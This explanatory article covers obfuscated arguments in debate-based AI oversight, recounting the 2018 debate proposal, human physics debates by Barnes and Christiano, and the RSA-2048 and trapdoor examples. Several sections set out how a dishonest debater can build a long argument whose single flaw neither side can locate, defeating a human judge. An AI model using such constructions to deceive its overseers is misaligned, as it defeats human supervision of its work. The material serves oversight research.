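# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of letting reviewers choose what to expand

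## Opening up a long argument one branch at a time

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, whose author and opponent both know it contains a flaw but can't find it with reasonable effort. The term comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. Many proposals in that field have a person check a small part of the work and draw a conclusion about the whole. For example, an AI might produce a large piece of software or a plan for an engineering project, and a reviewer with an afternoon to spare would open up a few parts. How much those parts reveal about the rest depends on who wrote the argument, who picks the parts, and what each of them knows.

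### A plan with a thousand leaves

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system. The plan has ten steps, each step rests on ten smaller tasks, and each task rests on ten statements that a person can check directly, such as that the backup of the pharmacy database restores without errors. This structure is an argument tree. The author splits the top claim, that the plan will work, into subclaims, and splits those again until each statement is simple enough for a person to judge. The statements at the bottom are the leaves, and this tree has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 of them. Opening up one step to see the tasks beneath it is an expansion, or drill-down.

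Now suppose that 999 leaves are true, one is false, and the plan fails if any leaf is false. An argument like this, in which every part has to hold, is conjunctive. For example, if the pharmacy backup does not restore, the hospital loses its prescriptions even if everything else works. The false leaf makes one task false, which makes one step false, which makes the plan fail. A person descending towards the flaw therefore meets one false branch and nine true ones at every level.

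Other arguments are less sensitive to individual errors. A conclusion that rests on a two-thirds majority of a large body of studies still holds if a few of the studies turn out to be bad. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two forms and notes that a single decisive mistake is much easier to hide in a conjunctive argument.

A patient reviewer could read all 1,000 leaves of the hospital plan. With six levels instead of three there would be a million.

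### The debate proposal of 2018

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, suggested a way to avoid reading the whole tree. Two AIs see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train the AIs by having them play it against each other, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. The paper leaves experiments to determine whether this holds in any particular setting.

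"AI safety via debate" opens with an example about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and her opponent Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objection, leaving out considerations such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer, and stops at a statement the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the merit of an opening move depends on an immense tree of possible games, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about the move.

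The recursive form of debate applies this to an argument tree. For the hospital plan, Alice lists her ten steps and Bob names one that he claims is false. Alice then lists the ten tasks beneath it, and Bob names one of those. They do this once more, and the judge checks only the leaf Bob picks. Bob wins if it is false, and Alice wins if it is true. Alice has written out only 30 of the tree's 1,110 statements.

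Opening one path is enough if Bob always knows which branch is false. A plan that will fail has at least one false step, so Bob names one. Alice must then defend that step, which has at least one false task beneath it. Each round narrows the dispute to a smaller false claim, until it reaches a leaf that the judge can see is false. If the plan is sound, Bob has no false step to name, and every path he could take ends at a true leaf.

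The 2018 paper illustrates this with an arithmetic example. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some large number x, which are too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie below x/2, which splits her claim in two. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong. Bob says which, and Alice splits that half again. For numbers up to a billion, about thirty halvings narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge adds and subtracts along the way, then tests that number for primality.

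The general result replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are solvable in polynomial time. If one AI may offer a solution, the judge can also confirm solutions it could not have found itself. If a second AI may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement x that survives every reply y from Bob, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Further exchanges lengthen the formula and widen the range of questions the judge can settle. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory and no limit on time. This means that for any problem in the class, there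 is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate produces the right answer. PSPACE includes playing a turn-limited version of Go perfectly and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of time steps.

The theorem assumes optimal play and sets no limit on the debaters' computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side must therefore be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Li and colleagues trace the difficulty to Bob's move, where he has to work out for himself which of Alice's subclaims is flawed. That can take far more computation than Alice spent writing them.

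Irving and colleagues offered their theorem as an analogy, so the assumption was not meant literally. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who went on to test debate with human debaters, explain in *Debate update* that they had hoped only that a trained AI would have learned good enough shortcuts to navigate an enormous tree without computing all of it. By the time they wrote the report, they considered this hope too optimistic.

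*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can solve, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters. Debate needs little of the judge's time, but it needs debaters who know a lot about where to point.

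### When nobody knows which branch is false

Without that knowledge, Bob has to guess. He has seen many such projects and is sure that the hospital plan will fail, but none of the ten steps looks worse to him than the others. He has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false step, then the same chance of picking the false task beneath it, and the same again for the false leaf, so his chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 1,000. In general, if an argument has q branches at each level and is d levels deep, a random path reaches a single flaw with probability 1/q^d.

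Bob loses if he picks a true branch even once, because everything beneath a true step is true and Alice can win by answering truthfully from then on. Partial knowledge helps him, but less as the tree gets deeper. If he picks the false branch 90% of the time at each level, he reaches the flaw in 73% of debates on a three-level tree and 53% on a six-level one. If he picks it half the time, the figures are about 13% and under 2%.

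Repeating the debate does not solve the problem either. A hundred random debates on the hospital plan catch the flaw with a probability of just under 10%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 debates, because random paths keep returning to leaves the judge has already seen. Reading all 1,000 leaves in order would take less work. A theoretical post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reaches the same conclusion: if exactly one of the author's answers is wrong and neither side knows which, the opponent has to check every step, so recursion saves no work.

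Random search works much better on arguments that can tolerate many errors. Suppose the plan would fail only if at least 100 of its leaves were false. Then a random path through a failing plan would hit a false leaf at least one time in ten, and thirty random paths would have about a 96% chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano would trust a large argument only if random search would expose a flaw, either because the argument is small enough to search or because it stays correct unless many of its parts are wrong.

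The case in which this approach fails came up in debates between people on physics questions, and the report of those debates is the standard account of an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too large for any simple search to find them. Mathematics has cleaner examples, in which finding the flaw would require factoring a number too large for any known method. The best honest reply from the debater opposing the argument is that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one of them is.

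A dishonest Bob can give the same reply to a sound plan. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who puts the chance of a hidden flaw low, and another who puts it high. Any leaf the judge opens will be true if the plan is sound, and almost certainly true if it is flawed.

A protocol is complete if an author with a true claim can win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if an opponent who follows the rules can defeat a false claim, whatever the author does. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a judge can accept everything to get completeness or reject everything to get soundness. Recursive debate with a guessing Bob is complete, since a sound plan has no false leaf for him to land on, but the protocol is not sound, since the flawed hospital plan passes 999 times in 1,000. If the judge instead ruled for Bob whenever he insisted that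 there was a flaw somewhere, no flawed plan would pass, but a dishonest Bob could defeat every sound plan. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, simple recursive debate must either give up soundness or expand the whole tree.

### Who wrote the plan, and who picks the branch

So far Alice has been trying to win. Many authors are merely fallible, meaning they make mistakes but answer questions about their work truthfully. A reviewer can ask a fallible author which steps it is least sure of, or which backups nobody has tested, and use the answers to choose where to look. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is then too pessimistic, though the reviewer can still miss a mistake that the author doesn't suspect.

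A strategic AI author shapes its plan to pass review, whether or not the plan is sound. If it can locate the flaw, it can make the false step look routine and leave the untidy-looking details in sound steps. But an equally capable opponent then has a fair chance of locating the flaw too. This is why Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters and suggest using one network for both roles. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which should make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not always easy to refute.

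Barnes and Christiano add cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Alice when she makes a statement, and Bob may question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has taken since. Alice must either settle the details of her argument in advance, which lets Bob directly challenge whichever detail is false, or risk giving the judge contradictory answers.

These defences do little against a strategic author who does not know where the flaw is, the only kind who produces obfuscated arguments in the strict sense. She knows that the plan cannot work and has split it up so that the flaw could be in any step. She gives her sincere estimate of each step, her saved copies have no reason to contradict her, and her activations cannot reveal a location she never worked out.

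The author, an equally capable opponent or a less capable reviewer can choose which branch to open. In ordinary work, the author often chooses, elaborating on the parts of a proposal that they think need it. A fallible author may well point to the weak spots, but a strategic author who knows the flaw will open one of the nine sound steps unless the rules ensure that this gives no advantage. In prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent first gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The author then chooses a branch, but opening it gains her points only if she correctly says whether the opponent's probability for it is too high or too low.

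The 2018 proposal lets the equally capable opponent choose which branch to open. Irving and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing debate with amplification, a related scheme in which a person breaks a question into subquestions for an AI to answer. Basic amplification needs a person who can think of the question that exposes a lie, whereas in debate the person only has to follow the exposure once another AI has found it. Debate can therefore work even when finding the right question is beyond human ability. A person who drills down into an AI's plan without a second AI's help has the harder task of finding that question alone.

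If the author knows where the flaw is, that reviewer lacks Bob's one advantage, which is that he is as able as the author. If the author doesn't know, Bob's ability doesn't help him choose a branch, so he and the reviewer both have to guess. Bob at least knows that the plan is false and will say so, but the reviewer may not know this. If she follows ten paths to ten different leaves of the hospital plan, there is a 99% chance that she will find all ten true.

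## Debates between people on physics questions

Irving and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Starting in 2019, a team at OpenAI ran such experiments with people in place of the AIs, and Barnes and Christiano published the results in December 2020. The team had fixed several problems by changing the rules of the debate, but it could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments.

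The team wanted rules under which someone who knows little about a subject could reliably get correct answers from people who know a lot. *Writeup*, an earlier account of the project by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to be lazy or wrong in a convincing way. Training an AI on human ratings creates the same incentive once the AI knows more physics than the raters. The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

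In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer while the other tried to win with a clearly worse one. The debaters were researchers, their colleagues and paid contractors who knew some physics. Many of the judges came from Mechanical Turk and Positly, websites where people do small tasks for money. The Positly workers judged poorly at first, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the team added a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition kept out people who might have solved the problems unaided.

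The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little calculation. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water and then melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The team's iceberg question is a harder version of this one, with several icebergs that contain different things. Other questions concerned a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. The train question is probably a version of one that 15ongm posted to a physics forum in *Conservation of Angular Momentum & Energy question*, which asks whether a streetcar's speed changes when it coasts without friction round a large circle and then switches to a small one. The participants in a second thread, *Linear speed of car coasting on two tracks*, begun by riddle_me_phys, conclude that the speed stays the same because nothing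 adds energy to the car. People may expect it to speed up because a skater does when she pulls in her arms.

The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong, that debaters reliably get right, and that no single remark could settle. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why the slinky behaves as it does, even though videos showed the behavior clearly.

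### Faults that new rules could fix

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and the dishonest debater could dodge questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand what "varying" meant, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. The debates remained unreliable even with very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

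Barnes discussed why physics debates can be hard to judge in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, someone who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which accusation to pursue, however closely she follows the debate.

The team divided the debates into rounds. In the 2019 version of the rules, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four short claims, then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last round alone. This is recursive debate in which both sides make an argument, so the honest debater presents her own case as well as attacking her opponent's. Debaters could easily reinterpret short claims later, so the team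 added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent.

A debater can also mislead a judge using only true claims. On the streetcar question, he could point out that the car will complete more laps per minute on the small track and let the judge conclude that it is going faster. The honest debater then has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano solve this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can choose to continue on that question and explain that a shorter lap takes less time at the same speed.

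They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because some sentences have no clear truth value. "The King of France is bald" is the standard example, since France has no king. Instead, judges chose the better of two answers to a question.

Another problem was deciding who picks the branch. If a randomly chosen debater picked each time, the dishonest one could pick the same question on each of his turns, and the debate might never reach a leaf. The team therefore added a rule that at the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater picks the branch, and if both will, one of them is chosen at random to pick it.

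Suppose a debater gains ten points for winning and loses one for each choice. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach a flaw finishes six points ahead. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument can also make four choices, but he has no flaw to reach, so he never recovers the points. Barnes told Filan that the penalty was needed because forcing a draw does almost as much damage as winning, since nobody can use the results if most debates end in draws. The penalty favours the honest debater only if she knows where the mistake is. If she has to guess, she loses the same number of points with little chance of recovering them.

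Debaters also have to be able to express uncertainty, but doing so accurately puts them at a disadvantage if the judge counts wins. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replace wins with a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points under which a debater expects to do best by reporting her real estimate. Under their rule, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability her opponent gave it. When the statement is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points. When it is false, he loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points. On average, he loses about 0.09 points per statement.

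Another rule deals with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may be sure that either claim A or claim B is wrong without knowing which. If she gives each a 50% chance separately, she seems to allow that both could be true. The rules let her make the second probability conditional on the first claim being true, so she can say that A has a 50% chance and that B has no chance if A is true. This expresses what she knows, but it doesn't help her choose between A and B when she has to pick a branch.

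### How to build an argument nobody can fault

The team had already met this difficulty in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, she was confident that without friction both jets must travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply higher pressure in one pipe and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

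Barnes and Christiano describe how a strategic author can create this situation deliberately. She looks for a subclaim related to the answer she has to defend that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. It also has to be substantial enough that being allowed to assume it when it is false would give real support to her answer. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, and she repeats the procedure on each of these parts. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

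The iceberg question can illustrate the first step. What follows is a simplified tree made up for the purpose, much smaller than the ones from the experiments. A floating berg pushes aside its own weight of water. When it melts, it becomes that same weight of water and exactly fills the space that its submerged part had occupied, so the level doesn't change. (This assumes fresh water and ignores the weight of the trapped air.) Alice has to defend the wrong answer, that the level rises, and she makes two claims:

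1. The ice will melt into more than 40 litres of water.
2. The submerged part of the berg takes up at most 40 litres.

If both claims were true, the water level would rise. Bob knows that the two volumes are equal, so he knows that exactly one claim is false. If the volume is 45 litres, the second claim is false, and if it is 35 litres, the first is false. But the iceberg has an irregular shape and a bubble of unknown size, and Bob's best guess is 40 litres. Alice chose that number because it was her best guess too. Neither of them knows which claim is false, and the rules require Bob to pick one.

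When Alice splits the claims further, a badly chosen subclaim can introduce a second false statement for Bob to find. Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how she can avoid this. The expression "X ⇒ Y" means "X implies Y", and it is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

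She then picks another uncertain statement, B, and supports A with two claims: B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She uses a third, C, to support A ⇒ F in the same way. There are now four leaves, and exactly one of them is false. Which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| Is A true? | Is the next statement true? | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
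| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If each uncertain statement is as likely to be true as false, each leaf has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. Every further level doubles the number of leaves without adding another flaw, so a ten-level tree has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false. Alice doesn't have to know whether any of the uncertain statements are true, but to reach the false leaf reliably, Bob would have to know whether A is true, then whether B or C is true, and so on for a new statement at every level.

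Bob may not benefit much if the argument has several flaws. Barnes and colleagues consider a debate about a count in which both sides can count short ranges exactly but only estimate long ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the range, then over their halves, and so on. In a long range, the excess is smaller than the normal error in the honest debater's estimate, so she has to pick a half at random. Each time, she leaves about half of the remaining errors behind. If there are ten rounds and 8 of the 1,024 final ranges contain an error, her chance of ending at one of them is below 1%.

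The physics trees work on the same principle but in ordinary language. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions beneath it are meant to together lead to the dishonest answer above. Barnes and Christiano built such trees for the iceberg, the circular track and the ball on a string. They could not tell at any early branch point which half contained the mistake, and they found no easier way to locate it than to examine every node.

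### Honest arguments look much the same

A judge could still reject obfuscated arguments if they looked different from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano tested this by drawing parts of the honest argument trees for two of the questions. Each tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded, and on the iceberg question only one branch had reached a leaf. Honest arguments were also fairly conjunctive.

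The debaters disagreed only slightly at the leaves. In the largest disagreement, an honest debater gave a statement a probability of about 100% and the opponent gave it 96%. One would expect small differences like this from an opponent who says there is a flaw somewhere but can't say where. For example, if he believed that one of 25 equally suspicious leaves was false, he would give each a 96% chance of being true.

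Judges find it very hard to settle a gap of four percentage points. Suppose the honest debater says a statement is 99.9% likely to be true and the dishonest debater says 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the judge should side with the honest debater only if she is at least 98.9% sure that the statement is true. If she is 95% sure, which would be high confidence for a layperson on a physics question, the scoring favours the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano found that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably unreasonable to ask.

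When the argument is obfuscated, the same numbers appear with the roles reversed, and checking one leaf barely helps the judge tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one. If she thinks both are equally likely and then finds that a random leaf of a 1,024-leaf tree is true, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to about 50.02%.

Barnes and Christiano considered whether an obfuscated argument might reveal its author's dishonesty, since nobody comes to believe an answer through such an argument. But an honest expert's argument in a debate may not match her own reasoning either. She may have recognised the right approach from long experience with similar problems, and she then has to build a step-by-step case for a judge who lacks that experience. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many things without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a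 layperson could check at every step.

Writing such an argument also gives an honest author new opportunities to make mistakes. In the honest iceberg tree, the author's answer was right, but according to the commentary she would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because she had not thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. She would have had to restructure that part to cover gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. Lowering the standard to allow for such mistakes would also make it easier for a strategic author to pass.

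### How strong the evidence is

As far as Barnes and Christiano can tell, they could build an obfuscated argument like this for every physics question they were studying. Computer scientists already knew that debate could fail when the best moves are too hard to compute. The new observation was that a dishonest person can often cause this failure in ordinary language, on questions unrelated to cryptography or formal proof.

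The evidence for that observation is limited. The team didn't publish how often obfuscated arguments beat honest opponents, or how accurate judges were with and without them. Few people took part, and the researchers themselves decided whether the dishonest trees could be told apart from honest ones. Barnes acknowledged in the interview with Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced. She also thought that some were less well disguised than others. In mechanics, she might be suspicious of an argument that tracks every force when a simpler one about energy would do. In quantum physics, which she doesn't know, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and judges are usually in that position.

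Readers of the 2020 report raised similar doubts in its comments. One noticed that in the ball-on-a-string tree, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, and asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. A better physicist might therefore have easily found some of the flaws that were hard for these debaters.

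The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion is often a feeling, from having solved many problems, that a certain approach will get messy. Her suspicion isn't enough, because she can't easily break that feeling down into steps for a judge to check.

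Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote any unsupported statement in the other's text. According to the reply, this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In complexity terms, the range of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which someone can write a proof of manageable length that a fast, randomised procedure can check.

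Barnes told Filan that she would like others to test whether people can distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but she doubted that a reassuring result would settle the matter. People rarely argue this way and may be bad at it, whereas an AI trained on many debates would have the practice and the incentive to become good at it.

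## The factoring of RSA-2048

A better physicist might have found the flaws in the physics arguments, but Barnes and Christiano also give a mathematical example in which no expert could find the flaw. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that the security company RSA Laboratories published as part of a factoring contest. The number is the product of two primes, and nobody has revealed what they are. Websites and banks rely on numbers of this kind because multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard, as Business Standard's *Explained* describes.

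Factoring has advanced quickly. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, which is less than half as long as RSA-2048 in binary. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) still puts RSA-2048 beyond the reach of conventional computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that false claims that someone had broken RSA spread on social media that November. The attack that Anthropic then published concerns a different kind of encryption. *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* (UA.News) gives an estimate that a quantum computer with about 22,600 specialised qubits could factor RSA-2048 in just over three days, but nobody has built such a computer. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example, but it would not solve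 the wider problem, because the physics arguments use no cryptography.

### A thousand halvings

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob, the honest debater, says it does. He can show this without finding one, by running a primality test. Barnes and Christiano don't specify a test, but an old one based on a theorem of Pierre de Fermat illustrates the idea. If n is a prime above 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 187 the remainder is 174, so 187 isn't prime. The remainder doesn't reveal the factors, 11 and 17. For RSA-2048 the calculation takes about 2,000 squarings of large numbers, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

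Alice, the dishonest debater, says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for RSA-2048 is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so Alice only has to rule out factors up to that limit. She splits her claim into two smaller ones, that there is no prime factor in the lower half of the range and that there is none in the upper half. Bob has to choose which claim to attack, and Alice splits that one the same way.

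With 187 the debate takes four rounds. The square root is below 16, so Alice starts with the range from 0 to 15, which contains the factor 11 but not 17:

| Round | Alice says there is no prime factor in | The claim Bob has to attack | Lower half = 0, upper half = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7, or in 8–15 | 8–15 | 1 |
| 2 | 8–11, or in 12–15 | 8–11 | 0 |
| 3 | 8–9, or in 10–11 | 10–11 | 1 |
| 4 | 10, or in 11 | 11 | 1 |

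The judge divides 187 by 11, gets 17, and rules for Bob. The last column is 1011, which is 11 in binary. Bob got one more digit of the factor from each correct choice.

RSA-2048 takes about 1,024 rounds. If Bob chose correctly in every round, his choices would give the smaller prime factor in binary, so a general method for choosing correctly would be a general method for factoring. If he tosses a coin each time, his chance of success is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

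Bob knows that people who make such numbers usually multiply two primes of about the same length. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 is therefore probably in the upper half of the range, so he could win the first round. Alice can prevent this by dividing the range somewhere other than its midpoint. In Barnes and Christiano's version, she chooses the point so that the debaters think a factor is equally likely to lie on either side.

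### The same complaint against an honest proof

Bob can't say which of Alice's claims is false, but he knows one must be, because his own argument is sound. His argument also has two steps. The first is that a lemma, here Fermat's theorem, is true. The second is that the lemma makes the test reliable whenever it identifies a number as composite.

Alice can likewise say that one of Bob's steps must be wrong, because her argument is sound, but that she can't tell which. Opening leaves barely helps the judge, as in the physics debates. All of Bob's leaves are true, and so are all of Alice's except the one that contains the factor. A judge who opened a million of Alice's leaves would almost certainly miss it.

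The judge could tell the two apart by checking every step of Bob's proof. But with the resources to do that, she wouldn't need a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both sides could instead write out their whole proofs, and an AI trained to imitate a human judge could check them for mistakes.

They don't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because Bob can point out that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so Alice should have been able to find any flaw in his proof. Suppose the judge starts at 50% and believes that a capable opponent would find any flaw in such a proof 99% of the time. When Alice finds none, the judge's confidence in the proof rises to 99%. Bob's failure to find a factor should hardly change the judge's view, because he would fail whether or not there was one. The judge could adopt a general rule against arguments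 that rest on a search nobody can carry out.

A reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't just verify all of Bob's steps. She probably could for a proof this short, which makes the example easier than the physics questions.

Bob's reply is weaker where nobody knows how hard a flaw would be to find. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Even if a flaw would be easy to find, the honest debater has to convince the judge of that, and an expert's intuition isn't enough.

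### What limited debaters can establish

In the original theory, debate between all-powerful AIs could settle every problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Nobody could read such a proof, but an all-powerful Bob could show the judge any flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano now believe that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA.

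The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited computing power who may lie. He sends Arthur a message whose length is polynomial in the length of the question, and Arthur checks it with a polynomial-time procedure that may use random numbers. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a procedure that meets two conditions:

- If the correct answer is yes, there is a message that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
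- If the correct answer is no, Arthur accepts each possible message with a probability of at most 1/3.

These are completeness and soundness with some error allowed. Arthur can reduce the error by repeating his check and taking a majority vote. With 101 repetitions, the error falls below 1 in 1,000.

Requiring a proof short enough to write down excludes much of what the 2018 proposal was meant to achieve. Perfect play in a turn-limited version of Go is in PSPACE, for example, but nobody knows of a short proof that a given opening move wins. Even when a short proof exists, the debaters may not be able to find it. If the smaller factor of RSA-2048 ends in a 3, the factor itself is a proof that Arthur could check quickly, but debaters who can't factor the number can't write that proof.

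Barnes and Christiano offer the MA limit as an analogy and don't prove a theorem about trained AIs. They reason that an honest debater with limited resources can vouch only for what she can verify. This still allows for arguments far too long for a person to read. Even within MA, debate might spare the judge most of the reading, which is the aim of doubly-efficient debate. In practice, they expect the arguments would have to be small relative to the computation used to train the AI. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument that is this small, or that could survive many errors.

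They see two ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws. Or they could look for reasons to trust what an AI has learned from its training data, without checking each conclusion through a debate.

### Two oracles and "I don't know"

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving use a mathematical model to study the gap between what an AI knows and what a person can judge. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary source that answers a question in a single step. Their model has two oracles, H, which represents human judgement, and D, which represents the heuristics an AI has learned in training. Each answers a question with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or ⊥ for "I don't know". D can answer every question H can, and some that H can't.

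The model also assumes that a longer series of steps, each simple enough for H, can reproduce any answer from D. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that consult D, and each answer takes 1,000 such steps to reproduce. Writing out everything takes a million steps. A recursive debate takes only 2,000, made up of the first 1,000 and the 1,000 that expand the one Bob picks. With t steps at each level and k levels, the total falls from about tᵏ to about k × t.

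To defeat this, Alice divides the possible factors of a large number into 1,000 intervals and claims that D has ruled out a factor in each one. D actually returns ⊥ every time. The number has two prime factors, so at most two of her 1,000 answers are wrong. Bob also gets ⊥ when he queries D, so he has to check every interval, which brings the total back to a million steps.

Almost all of Alice's answers are correct, but she is lying when she claims to know them. If the reviewer asked a fallible author about any interval, she would say that she didn't know, and the reviewer could reject the argument without expanding it. Asking a fallible author how she knows is therefore more useful than choosing a branch. A strategic author would pretend to know, so the reviewer has to detect the pretense.

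### Problems with a planted answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving propose a test for this. Bob picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He asks the copy whether various intervals contain a factor. If it claims to know that an interval containing one of his primes is empty, he can continue the debate on that question and win. If it answers "I don't know", he has to go back to the original argument and pick a step there. They call the planted answer a trapdoor.

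For the test to work, Bob must be able to make up a problem together with its answer, even though D can't solve problems of that kind. Alice must also be unable to tell the planted problems from the ones that come up in real debates. If Bob picks his primes in a slightly unusual way, she might notice and truthfully say that she doesn't know.

Some problems allow this, and others that look very similar don't. A cryptographic hash function turns its input into a string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Suppose the task is to find an input w that, combined with a given string x, produces a given output y. Bob can choose x and w at random and compute y from them. To anyone who doesn't know w, the result looks like an ordinary problem.

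If y has to be a fixed string, such as all zeros, Bob can no longer choose w first, because the output would almost certainly be something else. To plant an answer, he would have to solve the problem himself. The test works when Bob can adjust the question to fit his answer, as he can in many puzzles about networks. If the task is to find a large group of points that are all linked to each other, he can choose a group and add the missing links.

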